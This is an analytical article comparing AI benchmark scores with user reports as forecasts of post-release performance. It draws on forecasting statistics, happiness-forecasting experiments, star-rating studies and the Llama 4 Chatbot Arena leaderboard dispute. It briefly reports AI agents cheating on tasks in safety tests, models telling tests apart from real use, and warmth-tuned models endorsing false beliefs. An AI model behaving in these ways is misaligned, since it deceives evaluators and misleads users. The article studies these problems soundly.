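# Capability scores and user reports as forecasts of how AI systems perform after release

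## The two kinds of evidence and how a forecast is scored

Developers, buyers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to judge how a system will perform before people have used it much. They have two kinds of evidence. The first describes the product and includes its scores on standard tests, the results of safety checks and the documents its maker publishes. The second covers what happened when people used the system, or an earlier or similar one, and includes user ratings, votes, complaints and accident logs. When the two disagree, the choice between them depends on how well each has forecast results in the past.

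Suppose an insurance company wants a chat assistant for its claims staff. Assistant X answers 82% of a standard set of exam questions correctly, and Assistant Y answers 74%. Staff at other insurers who have tried both give Y 4.6 stars out of five and X 4.1. To choose using these scores, the company would need to decide what "better" means and find out how often, in past choices like this one, the product with the higher test score turned out better and how often the product with the higher user rating did.

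### What belongs to each kind

A capability score measures how well a system does set tasks on a fixed test, called a benchmark, without involving its ordinary users. The main example in *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is good evidence that a system can answer such questions. It is much weaker evidence of a general ability to reason, although developers have presented it as a stand-in for graduate-level reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, reports that few, if any, have been properly shown to measure the ability they are said to measure. Comparing a new benchmark with an old one does little to validate it if the old one is unsound.

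A safety evaluation is a pre-release test of whether a system produces harmful or forbidden behaviour. Developers run their own, and outside testers run similar tests on new releases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such results, includes a test of how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) cheat to complete ordinary work. In a report dated November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so the figure does not yet estimate how often a paying customer would encounter such cheating.

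Product documentation covers specifications, validation records and the "model cards" and "system cards" in which developers describe how they trained and tested a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists these cards among the prominent good practices in AI documentation. Much of the cards' content is capability scores and safety evaluations that the developer has chosen to publish.

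An experience report is any record of what happened when people used a system. Such reports include the star ratings in the insurance example, entries in a database of AI accidents, and votes between two anonymous answers, which are used to calculate the "arena ratings" that rank many chat models. A rating records a user's opinion, while a log of conversations also records faults that the user never noticed. Field-testing, in which an organisation tries a system in its real working environment, produces experience reports on purpose and can do so before a general release.

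### Four outcomes

The insurance company could judge the assistant's results in at least four ways. It could measure satisfaction, meaning whether its staff like the assistant, or task benefit, meaning whether they settle claims faster or with fewer mistakes. It could also measure the misbehaviour rate, such as the share of conversations in which the assistant invents a policy clause, or harm, such as a claimant losing money because of an invented clause.

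One of these outcomes can occur without the others. If a supervisor catches the invented clause, the assistant has misbehaved but the claimant is not harmed. If nobody catches it, the claims handler may still give the assistant five stars, since the loss falls on someone who never used it. Even a perfect record of users' opinions could miss all such harms, and Bengio and colleagues note that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties.

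Benefit is easily confused with the quality of the system's output. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define it as a change in what a person can do:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

$C$ is a list of measures of the person's capability, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they retain. $U$ measures a lasting change in skill if the "before" term is the person's level before they ever used the system, and immediate help if it is what they could do unaided at the same moment. The same assistant could score well on one version and badly on the other. Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a company deciding whether to give an AI coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant scores 89% on a programming benchmark and that engineers complete work tickets 32% faster with it. Neither number separates senior engineers from junior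 ones or covers the security engineers who have to deal with the resulting code.

They also collect 28 documented cases in which AI systems scored well but were not very useful in practice. Because these cases were picked to illustrate failures, they cannot show how often a good score goes with a good result. Estimating that requires a set of products with both a forecast and an outcome for each.

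### Scoring a forecast

Psychologists faced this problem with aptitude tests long before AI developers did. When an employer has applicants manipulate blocks, the score matters only if it forecasts something the employer cares about. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use this example and call the outcome of interest the criterion. An investigator gives the test, measures the criterion independently for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. The correlation expresses predictive validity if the criterion is measured some time after the test, and concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. Concurrent validity is a weaker basis for a forecast. A buyer who compares this week's benchmark table with this week's user ratings learns only whether the two agree now.

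Salaudeen and colleagues, following Cronbach and Meehl, treat validity as a property of the inference drawn from a test, not of the test itself. For example, Assistant X's exam score might forecast the accuracy of staff letters quite well but be no help in forecasting complaints from claimants.

A buyer who only has to pick one product can work with orderings. Rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from −1 when one reverses the other, through 0 when they are unrelated, to 1 when they are identical. Take five products, with rank 1 the best in each column:

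| Product | Rank by test | Rank by user ratings | Rank by later outcome | Squared gap, test to outcome | Squared gap, ratings to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 8 | 2 |

With $n$ products and no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

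where $d$ is the gap between a product's two ranks. For the test this gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6, and for the user ratings 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

There is very little evidence that the ratings predict better than the test, even though they scored much higher. The two disagree about only two pairs of products, A against B and D against E, and the ratings happened to be right both times. If the outcomes within each pair had been swapped, the test would have scored 0.9 and the ratings 0.6. If the two were equally good predictors and each disagreement were a coin toss, the ratings would be right about both pairs a quarter of the time. Luck could also explain the individual scores. Five products can finish in 120 orders, and 21 of those have a correlation of at least 0.6 with any ranking fixed in advance, so a random order would do at least as well as the test about one time in six.

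Real comparisons often have this problem. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance and the organisers used both a public test and a hidden one. On the planning track, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams. On the execution track, they correlated at −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. Because that interval includes both a strong reversal and moderate agreement, Patel and colleagues treat the result as suggestive only. Both correlations compare one test with another, and neither test involved ordinary users, so they measure whether a ranking carries over to new questions, which is easier than carrying over to deployment.

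A forecast can also be scored by how many pairs of products it puts in the right order. The five products in the table form ten pairs, of which the test orders seven correctly and the ratings nine; guessing would get five on average. User ratings of ordinary shop goods do much worse when scored against laboratory tests. *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared the average user ratings of 1,272 products, including car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms, with scores from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests goods. The product with the higher rating had the better test result only 57% of the time, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), the university's own account of the research. Ratings did not predict resale prices either. They may still reflect satisfaction, since buyers care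 about things a laboratory ignores, such as comfort or looks, but this defence is weaker for products such as smoke alarms.

A developer about to replace one version of an assistant with the next wants to know whether a given fault will become more or less common, and how common it will be, so an ordering is not enough. Predictions of direction can be scored by the share of faults for which the forecast correctly predicted a rise or a fall. Predictions of frequency can be scored by comparing the predicted rate with the rate after release. A ratio is more useful than a difference for this comparison, because one fault may be a thousand times rarer than another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of misbehaviour forecasts at OpenAI, divides the larger of the two rates by the smaller. If the true rate is 30 cases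 per 100,000 conversations, forecasts of 10 and 90 are both wrong by a factor of three.

A forecast can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a forecaster who always predicts double the true rate has a perfect rank correlation of 1 and is always off by a factor of two. But if a fault occurred 15 times per 100,000 conversations in the old version and occurs 10 times in the new one, this forecaster predicted 20 and got the direction wrong by predicting an increase.

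These numbers mean little without a baseline, and the obvious one is the guess that nothing will change. Suppose a fault occurred 20 times per 100,000 conversations in the last version, a new test leads the developer to predict 26, and the true rate turns out to be 22. The prediction has the right direction and is off by a factor of about 1.18, but repeating the old figure would have been off by only 1.10. Williams and colleagues found this kind of guess hard to beat. It takes little effort and is usually good when successive versions behave alike. Direction needs a similar check, because when most faults are becoming rarer, someone who always predicts a decrease will usually be right.

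A developer who makes the no-change guess is relying on experience reports, because the guess rests entirely on what happened when people used the previous version. If a pre-release test cannot improve on that guess, the previous version's record was the better forecast.

### Difficulties for any comparison

Experience reports exist only once someone has used the system. Before a first release, a forecaster has to rely on reports from a predecessor, a rival product or a small trial, and the people in a trial may differ from later users. A benchmark score is available on the first day. By the time a product has thousands of ratings, much of the outcome has already happened, so it is unfair to compare ratings from the sixth month with test scores from the first.

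Release decisions distort the record in the opposite direction. A developer may repair or withhold a system that does badly on a safety evaluation, so nobody observes how it would have behaved in public. The systems that are released may all have similar safety scores. Salaudeen and colleagues list this "restricted range" among the risks to a validity study because a real relationship is hard to detect when scores lie close together. A safety test could therefore appear to have no predictive value among released systems even though developers had used it to keep the worst ones off the market.

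Ratings raise a different problem when the outcome is also a rating, because early and later users may share a bias that will look like foresight. Suppose a product's average rating is the sum of its quality, its brand appeal and random noise, all independent of one another, and only the noise changes between early and later ratings. If all the products have the same quality, and brand appeal varies as much as the noise does, early ratings will still correlate at 0.5 with later ones, but that correlation will not be evidence about quality. De Langhe and colleagues found a bias of this sort in which expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than their test scores warranted. Voters who choose between chatbots' answers may likewise share a taste for a pleasing style.

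A separate measure of the outcome, such as the number of errors in settled claims, removes most of this. But that measure may be no better than what it is supposed to check. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's rating, then learning that seeing the patient straighten a desk blotter had swayed the psychiatrist. If the insurance company wants only contented staff, brand appeal is part of what it is paying for, and later ratings are the right measure.

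Experts are fairly pessimistic about tests on their own. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in pre-release evaluations and how they perform in the real world. They say many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure, and good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Testers also cannot think of every way a system might fail, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In one experiment they cite, researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or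 ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Without a count of those answers, the study does not show how often such failures happen.

Users' reports would not necessarily have done better. When a warm assistant confirms a user's mistaken belief, the user has little reason to complain and may well leave a good review.

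## Speed dates: a stranger's rating against a profile

Psychologists have compared descriptions with other people's reports as a basis for forecasting how much someone will enjoy an event, which is a simpler matter than how well a product will perform. Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and Rebecca Eyre of Harvard University and Timothy Wilson of the University of Virginia published two such experiments in *Science* in March 2009. They gave some people a description of a coming event and others only a stranger's reaction to it, then compared the forecasts with how people felt.

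### The two experiments

In the first experiment, undergraduate women each went on a five-minute "speed date" with one of eight male students. Before the date, each woman forecast how much she would enjoy it. Some had only a photograph of the man and a profile giving his name, age, height, hometown and favourite film, sport, book, song, food and college class (Time, *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like*, 2009). The others had only the rating, from 1 to 100, that another woman had given her own date with the same man. Each woman then saw the information she had lacked, so they all met their dates knowing the same things, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. After the date, each woman rated her enjoyment on the same scale.

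Thirty-three women took part and 25 made forecasts; the other eight presumably supplied the first rating of each man. Only about a dozen women forecast from a profile, and about a dozen from a stranger's rating. The average gap between forecast and experience was 49% smaller for the women who had seen a stranger's rating than for those who had seen a profile.

But after the date, when the women had seen both kinds of information, 75% thought the profile was a better guide than the stranger's rating to the date they had just had, and 84% thought a profile would be the better guide to a date with someone else.

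In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that another student would supposedly use to sort them into one of three personality types: A (positive), B (neutral) or C (negative). Half read full descriptions of the three types before forecasting how they would feel about the verdict. The other half read only how one student, from a separate group of 25, had felt about being classed as C. The researchers then gave everyone a C. Forecast errors were 63% smaller among those who had read the other student's reaction. When the researchers described the experiment to 63 further students, most expected the descriptions to be more useful than the reaction.

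Gilbert said in Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better "than knowing anything about the experience itself". The speed dates don't support so broad a claim, because the women with profiles had only a photograph and ten facts, which give hardly any idea of how a conversation will go. Contributors to *Extreme updating*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, made this objection soon after the study appeared. The objection is weaker against the second experiment, in which students had read a full description of the type they were about to be assigned.

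Another contributor suggested that seeing the rating might have changed how much the women enjoyed the date. A social psychology textbook describes a 1993 study in which women who saw another woman's assessment of a man moved their own towards it. Giving all the women the same information before the date does not remove this problem. If the rating moved everyone's enjoyment towards it, it would have seemed a better forecast than it was, and so would the predictions of the women who had relied on it.

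The men might also have made themselves sound better in their profiles than they were. Gilbert thought this unlikely because the women would then have expected too much, but they enjoyed the dates more than they had predicted.

### Why imagination misses

Gilbert and his colleagues blame the way people use a description. To make a forecast from a profile, a woman has to picture the date and judge how it makes her feel. People tend to picture the features that are certain and leave out those that are only likely, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness*. A woman might read that her date is tall and likes tennis, for example, and picture those traits but not his probable friendliness. That would explain why the women underestimated how much they would enjoy their dates.

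People usually expect bad news to upset them more than it does. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) had already described two causes. People underestimate how much the rest of their lives will occupy their thoughts, and they do not foresee how quickly they will come to terms with what happened. A student imagining an unflattering verdict may think only of how much it will hurt and forget that lunch and an essay deadline will soon take up their attention.

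A report avoids these errors because the person giving it has been through the whole event. An earlier experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, described in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009), shows this more clearly than the speed dates do. One group received a prize, did a tedious task and then said how they felt. A second group, who knew they would get the prize and do the task too, forecast their own feelings. Half of them learned what the prize was and forecast badly, arguably because they imagined the prize and neglected the tedium. The other half learned only how one member of the first group had felt, and they forecast accurately. They knew less about what was coming, but the report already included the effect of the task.

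### How alike people need to be

A report is useful only if the person giving it reacts much as the forecaster will. Gilbert argues that people usually react alike, because nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies, and because people tend to live among others with similar tastes. He accepts that there are exceptions, and Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) gives the example of favourite numbers, where a stranger's answer is no guide.

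The event also has to stay the same. Gilbert told Time that his first wife could not predict very well what his current wife would experience, because he had changed. The report should be honest, and it should be recent, because people misremember how they felt and tend to recall untypical occasions. The women who rated the speed dates had just been on them and, unlike some people who recommend hotels, had nothing to gain by misleading the next woman.

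A simple model gives an idea of how much agreement is enough. Suppose that everyone uses the rating scale in the same way, that any two people's ratings of a set of events correlate at $r$, and that one person's ratings have variance $\sigma^2$. Someone who adopts the average rating of $n$ strangers as a forecast can expect a squared error of

$$(1-r)\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

The baseline is to guess that every event will be about average, which gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. The average rating of $n$ strangers beats this baseline only if $r$ is greater than $1/(n+1)$. The correlation therefore has to exceed 0.5 with one stranger, but only 0.1 with nine. The threshold falls because averaging cancels out the strangers' quirks, though not the forecaster's own.

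Jokes are a hard case by this standard. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) used 14,000 people's ratings of the same 100 jokes. It split the people into communities of 250 and tested ways of predicting which of two jokes a person would prefer. Two people's ratings correlated at only 0.11 on average, and copying one random person was right for about 54% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On the model above, it would take about nine strangers to do better than assuming that every joke is average.

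The community average did much better for most people. It correctly predicted more than 70% of the choices of people with mainstream tastes, but it did worse than chance for those with unusual tastes. They need to find the few people who share their sense of humour, which takes experience. Giving more weight to people with similar tastes began to beat the plain average only after a person had rated about 15 jokes, because with fewer ratings, apparent similarity was too often a coincidence.

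Other people's opinions can also improve someone's judgment of how much they will enjoy a piece of music or a short film. Johannes Müller-Trede and three colleagues tested this in two studies for *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, a paper in *Management Science*. The first study had 108 participants, according to IESE, Müller-Trede's business school. The size of the improvement depended on how varied the crowd was, how closely its preferences matched the person's own and how well people could tell the items apart.

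Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, found that people believe a friend's reaction is a better guide than a stranger's, and that they rely on this belief too much. Sometimes the stranger's reaction was just as useful. The joke ratings suggest one possible reason. Two friends may have much in common but have discussed too few films or restaurants to know whether their tastes agree.

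### When people have both

Outside a laboratory, people who see others' reports usually see a description too, as a diner sees both reviews and a menu. Walsh and Ayton therefore tested what people do with both, using illness instead of dates. They asked students and a few university staff to imagine having kidney disease and to forecast their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read about dialysis, some learned only that ten people with an unnamed condition reported an average happiness of 6.5, and some read both. The 6.5 came from real kidney patients, and the 591 respondents in the analysis rated their own current happiness only slightly higher, at 6.8.

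Those who read only about dialysis made the most pessimistic forecasts. Those who also saw the patients' rating were more optimistic, and those who saw only the rating came closest to the patients' 6.5, though still below it. The description had weakened the effect of the rating. Nobody in the study developed kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to use the patients' rating to measure accuracy. This assumes that the respondents would have reacted as the patients did, which is part of what a test of such reports should establish.

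The respondents may have been relying on their own ideas about kidney disease, so a later study in the series used an invented illness, "piciloma". People still forecast that they would be happier than a low rating suggested and less happy than a high one suggested. A little adjustment towards the middle is sensible when the sample is small, because it may be unrepresentative, but the adjustment should shrink as the sample grows. When Walsh and Ayton raised the number of supposed patients from 10 to 1,000, people discounted the rating as much as before.

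### Star ratings and product quality

Whereas the women on speed dates trusted a stranger's rating too little, de Langhe and colleagues found that consumers trust online star ratings too much as a sign of objective quality. Their 1,272 products, from 120 categories, had a total of 344,157 ratings on Amazon, as The Fiscal Times reported, or about 270 each on average. Even so, the product with the higher rating was also the one *Consumer Reports* scored higher only 57% of the time, little better than the 54% that one random person achieved in predicting another's taste in jokes.

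One reason is that many products had too few ratings for a reliable average. More ratings would fix that, but not the bias towards expensive goods and premium brands, because averaging cancels only the errors that raters do not share.

*Consumer Reports* could itself be a poor judge of quality. Resale prices offer a partial check because reliable products that work well keep more of their value, according to de Langhe, quoted by CU Boulder. Star ratings predicted those prices less accurately than the magazine's scores did. The check is not entirely independent, because buyers of used goods may read the magazine too. Köcher and Köcher, in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, also found only a weak link between online ratings and the magazine's scores, but this comparison cannot show whether the magazine measures the right things.

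*Imperfect Progress*, a commentary on the study, defends user reviews, noting that only a small minority of consumers use *Consumer Reports* and arguing that reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality. This may well be true of written reviews, which can include details such as a wheel coming off a pushchair in its second month. De Langhe and colleagues tested the average star rating, which omits such details.

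Enjoyment is easier to report than quality because people experience it directly. After a speed date, a woman knows how much she enjoyed it, and the next woman wants to forecast how much she will enjoy hers. The owner of a child's car seat knows whether the straps are awkward but usually never learns how the seat performs in a crash. Most owners also haven't tried rival seats. Their ratings will mostly reflect convenience, even if they are honest and agree with one another.

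Rare harm is harder still to detect from reviews, even if every victim would notice and report it. Suppose a product injures one user in 10,000. A set of 270 reviews, each from a different randomly chosen user, has less than a 3% chance of including at least one injury. For a rival product that is ten times as dangerous, the chance is only about 24%, so a shopper who compared the two sets of reviews would usually find no injuries in either. The shopper would need about 30,000 reviews of the safer product for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

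## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: how votes can mislead

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks chat models by users' votes. Unlike shoppers leaving star ratings, voters compare two models side by side and learn which company made each one only after voting, so a premium brand gains no advantage. University researchers, mostly at Berkeley, launched the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

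Chatbot Arena votes are users' reports of their experience, and developers can collect them before a launch by entering unreleased models anonymously. These votes should help forecast how users will like the finished product, but they can mislead if the developer releases a different version. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high rating for a version of Llama 4 that it had not released, and the released version did much worse.

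### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, and the site shows two models' answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons because it is hard to get so many people to apply the same grading scale. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models.

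A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore gives each model an arena rating $R$, chosen so that the gap between two ratings indicates how often one model should beat the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 20-point lead means a 53% chance of winning, a 100-point lead 64% and a 400-point lead 91%. These chances depend only on the gap between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them.

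A program searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, ignoring ties, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The best fit puts A 70 points above B and B 70 points above C. The formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, and many people still call an arena rating an Elo score.

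The prediction for A and C assumes that a single number can describe a model's strength. If A is good at programming and C at poetry, the result depends on what visitors ask.

### The model Meta entered and the model it released

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a rating of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That was the second-best rating on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta's materials described this version, which the public could not download, as "optimized for conversationality".

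LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that, in these battles, the model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers than its competitors and often used emoticons. LMArena also tested the version Meta released, which ranked 32nd by April 12. Neighbouring models often had similar scores, so the fall in points was less dramatic than the fall in rank.

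A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He said users were reporting uneven quality because the services they used had not yet set the models up properly. This may explain some poor early results, but the model that scored 1417 was still a different one from the model those users had.

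LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to voters, and promised to change its policies. According to The Verge, Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, covers developers that make a model available on the site before release and want it rated at launch. They must confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it.

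Anyone who chose Llama 4 for its Arena score of 1417 would have expected the second-ranked model and received the 32nd. Voters had correctly judged the model they saw, but Meta applied their score to a different one. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who had been impressed by the second-place ranking, told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

Fixed tests of the released version gave a mixed forecast. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at release on a scale that combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, placed it just behind DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o on an index of seven tests. But on questions about the longest stories tested, it answered only 28.1% correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These ranks cannot be compared directly with its 32nd place on Chatbot Arena, because each list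 contains different models.

### Choosing the best of 27

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the site had deeper problems. They combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they sampled live battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. This method, which can misattribute some models, pointed to 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 launch and ten from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images.

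A developer could see the ratings of all its variants and publish only the best. This selective disclosure inflates the published rating even if the variants are equally good, because each rating depends partly on luck and the developer picks the luckiest variant.

Suppose Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good and each had received 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each variant's win rate would then have a standard error of 1.44 percentage points, or about 10 rating points, since each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring variant's rating would therefore be about 20 points too high on average, and it would seem to win 53% of its battles against equally good models.

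| Equal variants tested | Expected excess in the best rating | Apparent win rate against an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% |
| 2 | 6 points | 50.8% |
| 10 | 15 points | 52.2% |
| 27 | 20 points | 52.9% |
| 50 | 22 points | 53.2% |

Most of the advantage comes from the first few variants. Going from 25 to 50 variants adds only about 3 points. Quadrupling the votes for each variant would halve the advantage.

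Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose the higher of two ratings still benefits from noise. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

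The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. In a summary, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but its main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depended on how much the variants differed, an amount the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If each variant received 3,000 votes, the calculation used for the table gives about 14 points, so LMArena's figure is plausible for variants of equal quality.

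Variants usually differ, so part of the gain is usually real. Suppose the variants' true ratings and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer of 27 variants would then score about 28 points above the average, of which 14 would be luck and 14 a real advantage with Arena's voters. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence of private testing, but not a reason to keep the losing scores private.

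New votes correct for luck in the winning variant's early score. If its first 1,200 votes overstate its rating by 20 points and it then receives 3,600 more, a rating based on all 4,800 will be only about 5 points too high. A rating based on the new votes alone would have no such bias. But if a variant scores well because it suits tastes that most voters share, new votes will favor it too.

Singh and colleagues also said that an unstated policy favoured certain developers. LMArena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for. It had helped Cohere, the AI company where several of the researchers worked, to test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of those were the study's own experiments. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories,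 so smaller developers may not have known what the policy allowed. The researchers disclosed that they had begun the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

LMArena stressed that it published only the rating of the model a developer released. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) found this disappointing, because the developer can choose what to release after seeing the ratings. He wanted a footnote beside each top model with the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores.

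Under Arena's October 2026 policy, developers may still test several variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. But once the test of a public model begins, Arena completes it and publishes the score. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has also marked the rating of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after release. This addresses most of the risk that a high rating reflects luck in testing, but readers still cannot see how many variants were tested and rejected.

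### Unequal exposure, removals and training data

Some models appeared in far more battles than others. Singh and colleagues found that single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer using them.

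LMArena also disputed the claim that open models, which anyone can download, received less than 9% of the battles, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the 8.9% in *The Leaderboard Illusion* covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists models with downloadable weights but more restrictive licences separately, at 29.7%. The two categories total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

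Appearing more often makes a model's rating more precise and gives its developer more conversations to learn from. It does not in itself raise the rating, because the rating calculation accounts for the model's opponents and can give more weight to rare pairings. Arena's April 30 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), promised public models a "typically uniform" chance of selection but mentioned extra battles for new and leading models. By October, Arena had dropped that example and kept only a general exception for ranking integrity and user experience.

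Removals can distort ratings more directly. Of the 243 public models in the study, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and 88–89% of the open ones. A retired model's rating depends on the questions people asked while it was active, and the questions people ask change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models competing on two kinds of task, with the second kind gradually becoming more common. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order, with two models finishing too high and two too low. The researchers invented the models' strengths, so the simulation shows only that such an error is possible. LMArena promised to mark retired models more clearly, and according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it has kept a public list of them since June 15, 2025.

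Researchers in the study trained three copies of a small Cohere model, using Arena conversations for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. It preferred the Cohere model's answers 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had not made the model more knowledgeable.

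LMArena replied that ArenaHard differs from Chatbot Arena because its questions never change and no human votes on the answers. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But a correlation measured on ordinary models may not hold for a model trained to do well on this kind of prompt, so the experiment cannot show how much the model's Arena rating would have risen. It does show that a developer can learn what Arena's users tend to ask. Users also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those Cohere received from the site in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

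The 2026 policy still allows Arena to share conversations with developers who test unreleased models. Since July 2025, Arena has kept only a sample of the votes on the most common prompts to limit the effect of repeated questions, which removes about 10% of all votes.

### Who votes, and what they reward

Arena's voters are volunteers who like trying out chatbots, and software developers are overrepresented among them, according to Singh and colleagues. They pose many puzzles and mathematics questions. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. At the time of the study, the site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters. An insurer choosing an assistant to summarise long policy documents would therefore have learned little from the overall ranking.

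The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian could have risen in the ranking without being changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that voters have also become harder to please, although this has had little effect on which model they prefer.

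Arena has tried to make its results more useful to particular buyers. In November 2025, it added rankings for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine, and another for expert-level questions, which make up only 5.5% of prompts. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These conversations tend to be longer and harder, but the votes had two new biases, which Arena now corrects for. People favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

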